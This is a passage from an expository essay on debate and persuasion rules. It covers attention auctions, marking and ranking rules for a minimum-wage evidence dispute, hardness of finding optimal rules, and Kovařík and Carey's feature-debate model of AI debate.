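| A ranking of the five people | Reply with someone of higher rank | 10 |

The ranking does so badly because the listener's decision depends on only one of the five aspects. Side 1 wins if it holds the top-ranked aspect and loses otherwise.

In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet tested grouping rules on larger cases with one speaker. With 21 aspects, the speaker had to show three from the same group. The best rules they found by random search had an error of 47% with three groups, 36% with five, 26% with six and 21% with seven groups of three. Even 21% is well above the 12.5% for five aspects, though the speaker shows only a seventh of the aspects instead of two fifths. More groups reduce the error because they leave fewer winning combinations. With three large groups, a speaker who deserves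 to lose can nearly always find three favourable aspects in one of them.

Glazer and Rubinstein's point about language is weaker if debaters can do more than present favourable evidence. In the error-free debate where side 1 names three aspects and side 2 wins by disproving one, the rule fits in a sentence and singles out no particular aspect. The debate where side 1 may concede a point also removes every mistake, but its rule is harder to explain. Rules stated in ordinary words do so badly in the five-city case because a small vocabulary is combined with a ban on every move except showing evidence for one's own side.

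### Competing for the listener's attention

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, each debater gets a fixed share of the listener's time. In *When do simple policies win?* (Levy and Razin, 2010), debaters compete for that time. The listener has no right answer to discover, and Levy and Razin study which side the format favours. Blanchenay's slides explain a draft of the paper.

The listener has two slots of attention. One debater promotes a simple option and needs to win only one slot to explain it, while the other promotes a complex option and needs both. They compete for each slot in an *all-pay auction*, where the higher bidder wins but both pay what they bid. A bid could stand for money spent on advertising.

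Suppose the debaters bid for the slots in turn and see who won the first before bidding for the second. If the complex side wins the first slot, the two sides are evenly matched for the second and bid so high that neither can expect any profit. The complex side foresees this and doesn't bid for the first slot. The simple side makes the smallest allowed bid for one slot and always wins.

When the two sides bid for both slots at once, the simple side still needs only one, but has to choose it at random. If its choice were predictable, the complex side could outbid it there by a tiny amount. The complex side has to bid on both slots, since it doesn't know where the simple side will bid.

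If the smallest allowed bid is negligible and the prize is worth *v*, the simple side bids a random amount between 0 and *v*/2 on its chosen slot. The complex side bids nothing half the time. Otherwise it bids the same random amount on both slots, drawn from that range, and wins half of those contests. Overall, the complex side wins a quarter of the time and the simple side wins three quarters.

Blanchenay concludes from the two models that a sequential debate strengthens a side's existing advantage, whether it comes from being right or from being simple. The comparison is suggestive, but taking turns works differently in each model. In Levy and Razin's, it lets the complex side avoid a bidding war it can see would be pointless. In Glazer and Rubinstein's, it lets side 2 choose the right reply.

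The simple side's certain win also depends on the assumption that each debater would rather see the rival's option adopted than no option. If they preferred no option, the complex side would still compete for the second slot to keep the simple option from being adopted, and would sometimes succeed.

The result reverses when there are more than three slots of attention and a listener who has understood both options chooses the complex one with a high enough probability *p*. The complex side then wins more often than the simple side in both formats, and it does better when bids are sequential than when they are simultaneous. Under these conditions, a sequential debate always continues until the listener has understood both options, so its outcome depends only on *p*. With exactly three slots, the simple side keeps its advantage unless the listener is certain to prefer the complex option.

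In the published version, *When do simple policies win?* (2011), Levy and Razin again find that simple policies have an advantage when attention is scarce, even if the listener has enough for both sides to explain themselves fully. The advantage shrinks only when there are fairly many slots and complex policies strongly persuade the listener. The comparison between sequential and simultaneous debates, which was prominent in the 2010 draft's abstract, does not appear in the published one.

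## A dispute over the minimum wage: rules that reward the side with more evidence

Under the best rules for five aspects, the listener reaches the wrong conclusion only when the evidence splits three to two. Many disputes have more aspects and a less even split. Heckett and Conitzer study what a listener can do when one side has far more evidence than the other, but each side has more than enough to fill its time.

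In the main example, a politician is deciding whether to support a higher national minimum wage, and wants to know whether economic productivity mostly rose or fell when countries raised theirs. The politician has a list of 200 historical periods, such as the United States from 1980 to 2000, and believes that 40 of them include a minimum wage increase. Productivity moved in one direction in 32 of these 40 cases and in the opposite direction in the other eight. The politician doesn't know whether the 32 were rises or falls, and considers both equally likely.

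Two economists know the whole record. One wants the increase and the other opposes it, whatever the record shows. Both economists submit their cases at the same time, four each, and the politician checks all eight. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their own side loses immediately.

Both economists can easily find four good cases, so a politician who takes the cases at face value does no better than chance. But the economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 different sets of four, while the one with eight can choose from only 70. Having four times as many cases gives the first economist about 514 times as many choices. The politician therefore needs a rule that is easier to satisfy with more choices, like the circular rule for the three laboratories.

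Heckett and Conitzer suggest, for instance, that the politician could announce a preference for examples from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with more cases is more likely to have one that qualifies. If one case in ten qualifies, the economist with 32 cases has at least one qualifying case about 97% of the time, and the economist with eight does about 57% of the time. If the politician sided with the only economist to offer such a case, and tossed a coin if both or neither did, the politician would be wrong about 30% of the time.

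Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, had already shown that limiting a speaker's choice of which facts to disclose can help the listener. The seven-letter criterion doesn't forbid anything, but it also gives the listener some control over what the speaker shows. Heckett and Conitzer's own rules apply the same idea much more thoroughly.

### The game in symbols

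A *submission* here is a set of four cases, which Heckett and Conitzer treat as a single move. Let *A* be the set of all possible submissions. There are 64,684,950 ways to choose four periods out of 200. A debater may also submit nothing, so everyone always has a move available.

Each state *s* has a probability *P*(*s*). In that state, the debater who ought to win can make any submission in the set *C*<sub>w</sub>(*s*), and the debater who ought to lose can make any in the set *C*<sub>l</sub>(*s*). In the minimum wage example, *C*<sub>w</sub>(*s*) contains 35,960 submissions and *C*<sub>l</sub>(*s*) contains 70 in every state. Each economist is equally likely to be the one who ought to win.

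A persuasion rule, which Heckett and Conitzer call a "policy", is a function *M*. If debater 1 submits *a*<sub>1</sub> and debater 2 submits *a*<sub>2</sub>, debater 1 wins with probability *M*(1, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>), and otherwise debater 2 wins. Under a deterministic rule, this probability is always 0 or 1.

If the debaters know each other's evidence, they play a separate zero-sum game in each state. Let *w*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) be the value of that game to debater 1 when debater 2 ought to win, and *w*<sub>2</sub>(*s*) the value to debater 2 when debater 1 ought to win. In symbols, the error is:

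error = E[(*w*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>(*s*)) / 2]

The letter E stands for the expected value, or average.

Heckett and Conitzer also define a more general game, in which the two sides may have different kinds of arguments and each mistake counts in proportion to the harm it does the listener. This weighting addresses Glazer and Rubinstein's worry that their own model treats small and large mistakes alike.

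### When the economists know each other's evidence

The first rule works by marking, or "highlighting", some submissions at random. The politician prepares it as follows:

1. For each economist separately, the politician goes through every possible submission and marks it with probability 0.0045.
2. A marked submission beats an unmarked one. If neither economist makes a marked submission, a coin toss decides the debate.
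3. For every pair of marked submissions, one for each economist, the politician tosses a coin in advance and writes down who wins if that pair comes up.

The politician publishes all the marks and coin-toss results before the debate. Each economist then looks for marked submissions among those they can make. On average, the economist with 32 cases has about 162, and the economist with eight cases has 0.3. About 73% of the time, the economist with eight cases has none, and any marked submission from the other side then wins.

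Suppose the weaker economist has exactly one marked submission. Each of the stronger economist's 162 has an even chance of beating it, so the probability that none of them does is 1 in 2¹⁶². If the weaker economist has two, the stronger one must choose without seeing which of them will be submitted, and so looks for a single submission that beats both. Each of the 162 does this with probability 1/4, so at least one still almost certainly does.

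In general, let *X* be the number of marked submissions available to the side that ought to win, and *Y* the number available to the side that ought to lose. One of the first side's marked submissions beats all *Y* of the second side's with probability 2<sup>−*Y*</sup>. The probability that every one of the *X* submissions fails to do so is (1 − 2<sup>−*Y*</sup>)<sup>*X*</sup>. Averaging over the random marks gives an upper limit on the error:

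error ≤ E[(1 − 2<sup>−*Y*</sup>)<sup>*X*</sup>]

This is only an upper limit because it counts every debate without a submission that is sure to win as a loss. In many of these debates, the stronger economist would still win some of the time by choosing a submission at random.

In the minimum wage example, almost all of the danger comes from the rare draws in which the weaker economist has five or more marked submissions.

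| Marked submissions the weaker economist has | How often this happens | Chance that the stronger economist has no sure winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 99.6% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 0.37% | About 2 in a billion |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.6% |
| 6 or more | 0.0001% | About 9% |

Heckett and Conitzer use standard estimates for the tails of the distribution to show that the average is at most 0.000035, so the politician chooses correctly at least 99.99% of the time. Calculating the average directly gives a much smaller figure, about two mistakes in ten million debates.

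Suppose the politician instead checked eight of the 40 increases at random, without the economists, and followed the majority, tossing a coin if they split evenly. The politician would be wrong about 2% of the time. The debate also requires eight checks but is wrong far less often, because the economists have searched the rest of the record.

These figures are averages over all the rules that the politician's coin tosses could produce. Heckett and Conitzer's proof uses the fact that at least one of these rules must be as good as the average. The politician draws only one rule and could be unlucky, but the error can exceed a hundred times the average, or about 0.002%, in at most one draw in a hundred.

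The general result depends on the ratio *r* = *m*/*n*, where *m* is the smallest number of submissions the right side ever has and *n* is the largest number the wrong side ever has. As *r* grows, the lowest possible error falls faster than any power of 1/*r*. This holds for very large ratios, and when *r* is 514 the simplest version of the proof guarantees only that the error is at most about 4%. Heckett and Conitzer reach 0.0035% by adjusting the marking probability and the steps of the estimate for the example. If *m* and *n* are wrong in some states, the guarantee weakens by no more than the probability of those states.

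The stronger economist has to know which marked submissions the weaker one can make to tell which of the 162 to use. Without that knowledge, a contest between two marked submissions would be close to a coin toss. The weaker economist has at least one marked submission about 27% of the time, so the error would rise to roughly 14%.

In the scanner example, each side could work out the other's evidence from its own, because a report that didn't favour one machine had to favour the other. Here most of the 200 periods support neither side, so an economist who knew only their own 32 cases couldn't tell which of the remaining 168 periods were the other side's eight. Heckett and Conitzer think it is reasonable to assume that these economists, as experts on the entire record, know each other's evidence, but they also provide a rule that works without this assumption.

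### When the economists don't know each other's evidence

For the second rule, the politician ranks all the possible submissions of both economists in a single random order. Each set of four periods appears twice, once for each economist, so the order has 129,369,900 places. The economist with the higher-ranked submission wins, and submitting nothing ranks below everything else.

Each economist should make the highest-ranked submission available to them, because if any of their submissions would beat the rival's, that one would too. This holds whatever the rival does, so neither economist has to guess, choose at random, or know anything about the other's evidence.

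In any state, the two economists have 36,030 submissions between them, and each is equally likely to rank highest. The economist who ought to lose has 70 of these, so the error is 70/36,030, or about 0.19%. More generally, the average error is the wrong side's share of all the available submissions:

error = E[|*C*<sub>l</sub>(*s*)| / (|*C*<sub>w</sub>(*s*)| + |*C*<sub>l</sub>(*s*)|)]

The vertical bars denote the number of submissions in the set. If neither side has anything to submit, the error in that state is 1/2. The ranking rule also works when the debaters know each other's evidence, and it extends easily to more than two debaters.

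The ranking rule makes about a tenth as many mistakes as random inspection, but about 10,000 times as many as the marking rule makes when the economists know each other's evidence. The ranking rule's error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*r*, and Heckett and Conitzer prove that no rule can improve on this rate in every debate with private information.

The proof uses a debate with *m* possible arguments. The right side has all of them, but doesn't know which *n* the wrong side has been given at random. If both sides had all *m* arguments, they would be playing an ordinary zero-sum game, and each would have a best strategy. In the real debate, the wrong side can draw an argument according to its best strategy from that game, show it if it is among the *n*, and otherwise show nothing.

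With probability *n*/*m*, the wrong side holds the argument it draws, and it then does at least as well as it would have in the imagined game. The two debaters' values in that game add up to 1, and each debater is equally likely to be wrong, so the wrong side's average value is 1/2. The error is therefore at least *n*/(2*m*) under any rule.

The ranking rule's error in this debate is *n*/(*m* + *n*), which is always less than twice that minimum. With 100 arguments against 10,000, for example, the minimum is 0.5% and the ranking rule's error is just under 1%. So another rule could reduce the error only a little in the worst case. In other debates, including the one about the minimum wage, a better rule might exist.

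If the right side in the same debate could see which arguments the wrong side had, the corresponding minimum would be (2*n* − *m*)/(2*m*). This is zero or negative when the right side has at least twice as many arguments as the wrong side, so it no longer rules out a perfect result.

With private information, extra arguments for the right side can also, oddly, make the listener worse off. Suppose the possible arguments are rock, paper and scissors. The wrong side holds one, and the right side holds the one that beats it. If the listener applies the usual rules of the game, the right side always wins.

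If the right side instead has all three arguments, it no longer knows what the wrong side holds, so it has to guess, and the error is at least 1/6 under any rule. Before, the right side could infer its rival's argument from its own single argument, which was also the correct reply. When the debaters know each other's evidence, extra arguments for the right side cannot increase the error, because that side can ignore them.

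In this example, by contrast, the ranking rule's error falls from 1/2 with one argument each to 1/4 with three arguments against one. The rule doesn't use anything a debater could infer about the rival, so losing that inference doesn't affect it.

### When a lottery helps

The count of mistakes for five aspects was based on the assumption that each pair of arguments has a definite winner. Heckett and Conitzer show that in some debates the listener does better by tossing a coin after certain pairs. Their example has four possible arguments, which both sides can sometimes hold at once.

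| Probability of the state | Right side holds | Wrong side holds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 |
| 30% | 0 | 2 |
| 6% | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 4% | 3 | 0, 1, 2 |

The first three states follow the rock, paper, scissors pattern again, so the listener should let argument 1 beat argument 0, 2 beat 1, and 0 beat 2. Argument 3 is harder to judge because only the wrong side has it in the fourth state and only the right side has it in the fifth. If the listener tosses a coin whenever someone shows argument 3, each side wins half the time in both of these states, so the error is half of 10%, or 5%.

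Suppose instead that the listener has to name a definite winner. If argument 3 beats the other three, the wrong side always wins in the fourth state, and the error is 6%. If argument 3 loses to one of them, the wrong side always wins in the fifth state. The wrong side also wins at least a third of the time in the fourth state by picking argument 0, 1 or 2 at random, so the error is at least 6%. The listener can reduce the error slightly by letting silence beat argument 3, but Heckett and Conitzer prove that no definite rule has an error below 5.6%.

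Making the debaters themselves choose at random can also help. If the fifth state never occurs and the fourth has a probability of 10%, the same rule still has an error of 5%, and the debaters choose at random in the fourth state. Any rule that lets both debaters play well without ever choosing at random has an error of at least 10%.

Coin tosses help only a little in the first example, and neither example shows whether they would help in the debate with five aspects. But the first example does show that they can help when there are two debaters. By contrast, Glazer and Rubinstein proved in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* that with a single speaker and finitely many states, some definite rule is always as good as any lottery.

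The proof removes the lotteries one at a time, starting with the statements that the listener accepts with the lowest probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the speaker mostly deserves to win in the states where they would use one of these statements, the listener can raise the probability to the next level in use without making more mistakes. If not, the listener can reduce it to zero. Either change removes one lottery and leaves the other states unaffected. With two debaters, a change to one pair of arguments can alter both sides' strategies in several states at once, so the same steps no longer work.

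Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, traced the one-speaker result to a condition called concavity, which roughly means that the listener gains nothing from a gamble. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2017) found a class of problems with several informed parties in which lotteries don't help either. A coin toss does reduce the error in the debate with four arguments, so that debate must lie outside this class.

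### The difficulty of finding the best rule

The marking and ranking rules are general recipes, and a rule designed for a particular debate might do better. Once someone has proposed a rule, a computer can calculate its error in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Complexity theorists treat this as the test of whether a computation is feasible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

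Finding the best rule is much harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is *NP-complete*. A yes-or-no problem is NP-complete if a computer can, in polynomial time, both check a proposed solution and translate any other problem whose solutions can be checked that quickly into this one. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

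The proof turns a logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of several clauses, such as "x is true or y is false". Heckett and Conitzer create one state for each variable, in which debater 1 ought to win, and one for each clause, in which debater 2 ought to win.

In the state for x, debater 1 can play "x is true" or "x is false", and debater 2 can play any move that concerns x. An error-free rule must make one of debater 1's moves unbeatable, and that move gives x its value. In the state for the clause, debater 2 can point to either of its conditions, and debater 1 can play the opposite of either. Suppose debater 2's unbeatable move is to point to "x is true". That move must beat "x is false", so "x is false" can't be the unbeatable move in the state for x. So x must be true, and the clause holds. An error-free rule therefore gives a solution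 to the puzzle, and the converse also holds.

Most experts expect that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, but no one has proved this, and a proof would settle the question of P versus NP. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of an algebraic version of this conjecture. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proof.

The hardness result covers arbitrary debates, where the list of who can say what in each state may be very complicated. A listener can still reach a very low error when one side has far more to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether a computer could quickly find the best rule for some natural kinds of debate.

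### Using the rules

Writing out a rule for the minimum wage debate in full would take a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. There are also roughly 10⁵⁰ possible states, so nobody could calculate a rule's error by checking each one. Heckett and Conitzer ask how to describe such large games concisely, and whether debaters would still respond well to a compressed description of the rule.

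In this example, the politician could probably replace the table with a published formula that turns any submission, or any pair of submissions, into a number that looks random. The stronger economist would then have 35,960 submissions to check against the weaker one's 70, or about 2.5 million pairs, which is a small job for a computer. But the job grows quickly with the number of cases. An economist who had to choose ten cases out of 200 would have over 2 × 10¹⁶ submissions to search.

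A debater gains nothing from submissions they never consider, so the low error figures depend on thorough searching as well as on having the evidence. If the stronger economist looked at only 1,000 of their 35,960 possible submissions before choosing, while the weaker one looked at all 70, the error under the ranking rule would rise from 0.19% to about 6.5%.

Heckett and Conitzer also assume commitment, though under their two rules the politician would seldom want to break the promise. The best of 35,960 submissions will nearly always rank higher than the best of 70, so a high rank is evidence of a large supply. The same is true of the marking rule, because the stronger economist almost always has a submission that wins. The promise would still help ensure that the economists expect this rule rather than another.

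It is harder to say whether the listener needs commitment in such debates generally. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a condition under which a listener gains nothing from commitment, but excludes sets of Nash equilibria, so the result doesn't directly cover two debaters who play against each other.

Even a listener who keeps every promise can't always enforce the rule they want. Heckett and Conitzer point out that a debate in turns can be treated as a simultaneous one if each side chooses a complete plan at the start. Suppose debater 1 goes left or right, and then debater 2 does the same. One plan for debater 2 is "always go left", and another is "copy debater 1". If debater 1 goes left, both plans lead to the same moves, so the listener can't reward one plan and punish the other. Heckett and Conitzer don't know whether they can still get such low errors under this kind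 of restriction.

The framework assumes that the listener knows the probability of every state, but the two rules require much less. The politician can draw up the ranking without any probabilities, and needs them only to predict how often the ranking will fail. For the marking rule, the politician can choose a sensible marking probability with only a rough idea of how many submissions each side has.

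A wrong guess about the split of evidence between the two sides matters more. If the 40 cases split 22 to 18 instead of 32 to 8, the two economists have 7,315 and 3,060 possible submissions, and the error under the ranking rule is about 29%. A politician who believed the split was 32 to 8 would be far too confident in the result.

Both rules also assume that the right side has more evidence. The general framework doesn't require this, and in the example with four arguments the wrong side had more in two of the five states. But the marking and ranking rules measure only how many submissions a debater can choose from. They give a small territory the same weight as a large country, and a doubtful study the same weight as a careful one, provided each passes the politician's check. A debater would also gain by splitting one long period into several short ones, but the politician prevents this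 by fixing the list of 200 periods in advance. If the eight cases were the ones that should settle the question, the ranking rule would pick the wrong economist 99.8% of the time.

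## More arguments at once: from one each to any number

Heckett and Conitzer let each economist submit four cases, while Glazer and Rubinstein let each debater show only one aspect. When there are five aspects, every rule leads to some mistakes if each debater gets one argument, but the listener can avoid all mistakes if each gets two.

### Two arguments each

Glazer and Rubinstein limited the whole debate to two arguments, so they didn't look for a rule that uses four. One is easy to construct. We can put the five aspects on a circle again and give each pair a partner. If the two aspects in a pair are neighbours, moving both of them two places round the circle gives the partner. If they aren't, moving both one place gives it.

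| Neighbours | Partner | Not neighbours | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 3, 4 | 5, 1 | 3, 5 | 4, 1 |
| 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 5, 2 |
| 5, 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 2 | 1, 3 |

Each pair of aspects has a partner pair that shares no aspect with it, and no two pairs have the same partner. The debaters simultaneously show two aspects each. Side 1 wins if it shows the partner of side 2's pair, and otherwise side 2 wins. A debater who can't show two aspects loses.

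In 12 of the 32 states, one side holds four or five aspects, so the other can't show two and rightly loses. In the other 20, the aspects split three to two, and the minority has only one pair to show. For example, if side 2 holds 3 and 5, then side 1 holds the partner pair, 4 and 1, because it holds every aspect that side 2 doesn't, and so side 1 wins.

Now suppose side 1 is the minority and holds 1 and 2. That pair is the partner of 4 and 5 only, so side 2 can win by showing 3 and 4, or 3 and 5. The other states work the same way, so the number of mistakes falls from at least four and a half to zero.

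After a close debate, the listener has seen two aspects favouring each side, so the fifth decides who is right. The listener never sees the fifth aspect, but can work out which side it favours from whether side 1 managed to show the partner.

The same construction works for any odd number of aspects. If there are 2*m* + 1, each side shows *m*, and every set of *m* aspects must have its own partner, another set of *m* aspects that shares none with it. Each set has *m* + 1 possible partners, because a partner contains all but one of the *m* + 1 aspects outside the set. For the same reason, each set is a possible partner for *m* + 1 others.

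Any *q* sets therefore have *q*(*m* + 1) links to possible partners. Each partner has at most *m* + 1 of those links, so the *q* sets have at least *q* possible partners between them. Hall's theorem, a standard result in combinatorics, guarantees a complete pairing whenever this condition holds.

The listener then always chooses correctly. A minority with fewer than *m* aspects can't show *m* of them, and a minority with exactly *m* has only one set to show. If side 1 has the majority, it holds the partner of that set. If side 2 has the majority, it can choose from *m* + 1 sets and has to avoid only one. With three aspects, *m* is 1, and this is the circular rule for the three laboratories. This construction doesn't settle whether fewer than *m* arguments each would also be enough with seven or more aspects.

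With five aspects, the perfect rule requires the listener to hear four arguments, two from each speaker, whereas a single speaker could prove a majority with three. Two arguments each are therefore a poor choice if the listener's time is scarce. They make more sense if each speaker can present only two, because hearing one speaker with two arguments leaves the listener with at least four mistakes.

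Three arguments are also enough for a simultaneous debate if side 1 shows two aspects and side 2 shows one. Side 2 wins only if it shows the aspect that comes next on the circle after side 1's pair. It needs aspect 3 if side 1 shows 1 and 2, aspect 4 if side 1 shows 1 and 3, and aspect 2 if side 1 shows 4 and 1. As before, a debater who can't show enough aspects loses.

If side 1 holds only two aspects, side 2 holds the next one and wins by showing it. If side 1 holds three, it can choose two of them so that the third comes next. With 1, 2 and 4, for example, it shows 4 and 1, and side 2 would need aspect 2 to win, which it doesn't hold. With four or five aspects, side 1 can do the same with any three of them. This debate also produces no mistakes, and it takes no more arguments than a single speaker would need. With 2*m* + 1 aspects, *m* arguments from one side and one from the other are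 enough, by the same kind of pairing.

Asking for more arguments doesn't help unless the listener has a rule that makes good use of them. Chevaleyre and Maudet give a formula for the error when a single speaker can win by showing any *k* favourable aspects. With 21 aspects, the error is almost 50% for three arguments, 31% for nine, 17% for ten, and zero only at eleven, when the speaker has to prove a majority. For nine arguments, accepting only about 100,000 randomly chosen sets out of the 293,930 possible reduced the error from 31% to 8%.

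They also considered a listener who names one particular set of aspects and accepts nothing else. With 20 aspects, the error is about 40% if the set contains one aspect, and it rises towards 50% as the set grows. A larger set is harder to satisfy whether the speaker is right or wrong, and the listener can't learn anything from the speaker's choice of aspects because the set is fixed.

### More cases in the minimum wage dispute

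In the minimum wage dispute, where one economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has eight, the error under the ranking rule is the weaker economist's share of all the submissions available. If each submission contains *k* cases, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, then:

error = C(8, *k*) / (C(32, *k*) + C(8, *k*))

The last column below shows how often the politician would be wrong after checking 2*k* of the 40 increases at random, following the majority and tossing a coin to break ties. The debate requires the same number of checks.

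| Cases from each economist | Submissions for the stronger side | Submissions for the weaker side | Error under the ranking rule | Error with random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 201,376 | 56 | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 10,518,300 | 1 | 0.00001% | 0.008% |
| 9 | 28,048,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

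When each economist chooses one case, debate is no better than random checks, because the highest-ranked of the 40 cases decides the debate, which amounts to picking one case at random. Debate does better only when the economists choose sets of cases.

Submitting sets of cases magnifies a lead because the weaker side runs out of cases faster. The stronger economist has 32 choices for the first case and the weaker one has eight, a ratio of 4. For the second case they have 31 and seven, a ratio of about 4.4. The next two ratios are 5 and 5.8. Ignoring the order of cases within a submission reduces both totals by the same factor, so it doesn't change the overall ratio. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 514, the stronger side's advantage when each submits four cases.

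The error falls much more slowly when the lead is narrow. If the cases split 22 to 18, the error is 45% with one case each and still 6% with ten. It doesn't reach zero until each economist has to submit 19 cases.

At nine cases each, the debate always gives the right answer but uses more checks than necessary. A politician who is sure of the 32 to 8 split could ask one economist for nine cases and check only those. Seventeen random checks would also be enough, since at most eight could support the weaker side. The ranking rule is most useful at around three or four cases each, where the politician can check only a few and the weaker economist can still fill the quota.

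This accuracy requires the debaters to search longer. With eight cases each, the stronger economist has to find the best of more than ten million submissions, while the weaker one has nothing to search. If neither economist can consider more than 1,000 submissions, the error is 5.3% with two or three cases each and 6.5% with four. Beyond two cases, the stronger economist has more submissions than they can examine, so the extra ones don't help. The error falls again only when the weaker economist starts to run out of submissions, reaching 0.1% with eight cases each.

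The politician could make the search easy by giving every case a score and ranking submissions by their total. Each economist would then submit their highest-scoring cases. But submissions that share a high-scoring case would all do well together, so the 35,960 submissions would no longer be separate chances to win, and much of the advantage of having so many would disappear.

### Feature debate

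These rules all depend on a listener who designs the contest and promises to stick to it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a listener who simply updates on whatever the debaters reveal. Its model, *feature debate*, generalises the experiment in which two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit.

In this model, a possible world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debate is about the value of some function *f* of these features, which also lies between 0 and 1 and might be the probability that a picture shows a cat. Both debaters know every feature. Each names an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*.

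The debaters reveal only true values, because the listener can check one feature and a rival would point out any lie. They may reveal features that hurt their own case and may choose any answer, so neither has a fixed side. The listener knows how likely each world is and updates correctly on each feature, except that it assumes nobody selected the features strategically.

If the listener ends with belief *b*, and the debaters answered *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the first debater's payoff is:

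|*b* − *a*<sub>2</sub>| − |*b* − *a*<sub>1</sub>|

The second debater's payoff is the negative of this, so each debater wants the listener's final belief to be close to their own answer and far from the rival's. Kovařík and Carey measure a debate by how far the winning answer can be from the true value of *f*, whereas the earlier models measured error as a probability.

This listener would do badly with five aspects and two arguments each. If side 1 holds three aspects, each side can still show two, which leaves the listener's belief at 50%. Under the partner rule, the listener judges the same state correctly because the rule makes the debaters' choices informative.

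### Why the order can matter

Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. The listener thinks each switch is up with probability 1%, independently of the other. In fact both are up, so the lamp is off. One debater says it is on and the other says it is off. Each may reveal the left switch, the right switch or something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall. This is a small case of one of Kovařík and Carey's examples. The table gives the listener's final belief that the lamp is on.

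| | "Off" shows left | "Off" shows right | "Off" shows the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"On" shows left** | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| **"On" shows right** | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| **"On" shows the wall** | 99% | 99% | 2% |

A listener who sees only that one switch is up will believe the lamp is on, because the other switch is probably down. Seeing that both switches are up proves that the lamp is off.

If the debater for "on" goes first, showing a switch is a mistake, because the rival will show the other one. Showing the wall is better, but the rival can then talk about the wall too, and the belief stays at 2%. If the debater for "on" goes second, they can always bring the belief to 99%.

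In general, let *b*(*i*, *j*) be the final belief when the debater who wants a high belief reveals feature *i* and the one who wants a low belief reveals *j*. With one argument each, the two results are:

- max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *b*(*i*, *j*) if the debater who wants a high belief goes first
- min<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> *b*(*i*, *j*) if the debater who wants a low belief goes first

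The first is never greater than the second, because going second is never a disadvantage. With *N* arguments each, the maximum and minimum alternate *N* times. Kovařík and Carey prove that, if a coin toss decides who starts, the best answers to name are exactly those between the two results. A debater who names an answer outside this range loses, on average, half the answer's distance from the range. The winning answer can therefore be as far from the truth as the farther end of the range. In the lamp example, any answer between 2% and 99% is optimal, though the truth is 0%.

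If the debaters for "on" and "off" reveal one feature each at the same time, the listener's average belief in "on" is still between 2% and 99%. The debater for "on" has a move that guarantees at least 2% even when the rival sees it before replying, so it also guarantees at least 2% when the rival doesn't. The debater for "off" can likewise keep the average belief from rising above 99%. In this example, each debater does best by choosing at random among the three moves, with probabilities close to a third, and the average belief is about 66%. Arguing simultaneously removes the advantage of speaking last, but the listener is still far from the truth.

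If the listener is right about the switches, both are up only one time in 10,000, so this failure is rare. But if the listener wrongly thinks that switches are hardly ever up, the failure could happen all the time. Kovařík and Carey make this point about biased judges in general.

They also suggest testing whether changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the outcome. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth, because the winning answer can be wrong by at least half the gap between the two results. A small gap proves little, though, because the gap is zero if the listener's belief is wrong in the same way whoever goes first.

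### When each argument stands alone

The order stops mattering when the features are independent evidence about a hidden fact, meaning that a listener who knew that fact would learn nothing about one feature from another. Each feature then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the listener has heard. Kovařík and Carey use the logarithm of the odds, so the arguments add up.

Suppose the odds of "yes" start even. The debater for "yes" has three pieces of evidence, which multiply those odds by 4, 3 and 2. The debater for "no" has two, which divide them by 5 and 2. Each debater does best by revealing their strongest evidence, whatever the rival reveals and whoever goes first. The two limits are therefore equal, so a simultaneous debate gives the same result as one in which the debaters take turns.

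That result can be wrong if the debate is too short. After one argument each, the odds of "yes" are 4 to 5, or 44%. After two each, they are 12 to 10, or 55%. The third piece of evidence for "yes" brings them to 24 to 10, or 71%, which is the right answer given everything the debaters know. Measured in log odds, the listener's error at any point is the difference in strength between the evidence each side has left to reveal.

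If the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, the listener can limit this mistake. After two arguments each, the weaker argument for "no" has halved the odds, so each further argument for "no" can at most halve them again. The listener can stop once the losing side can no longer catch up in the time remaining.

Independent evidence of equal strength is hardest for this listener. If every argument counts the same, the two sides cancel out as long as both have arguments to present. This is why the politician learns nothing by taking each economist's four cases at face value.

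### How many arguments are enough

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* arguments per debater are enough, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features, whatever the other does. Kovařík and Carey show that with *N* + 1 relevant features, the winning answer is completely wrong in the worst case, and in some debates it is off by 1/2 on average.

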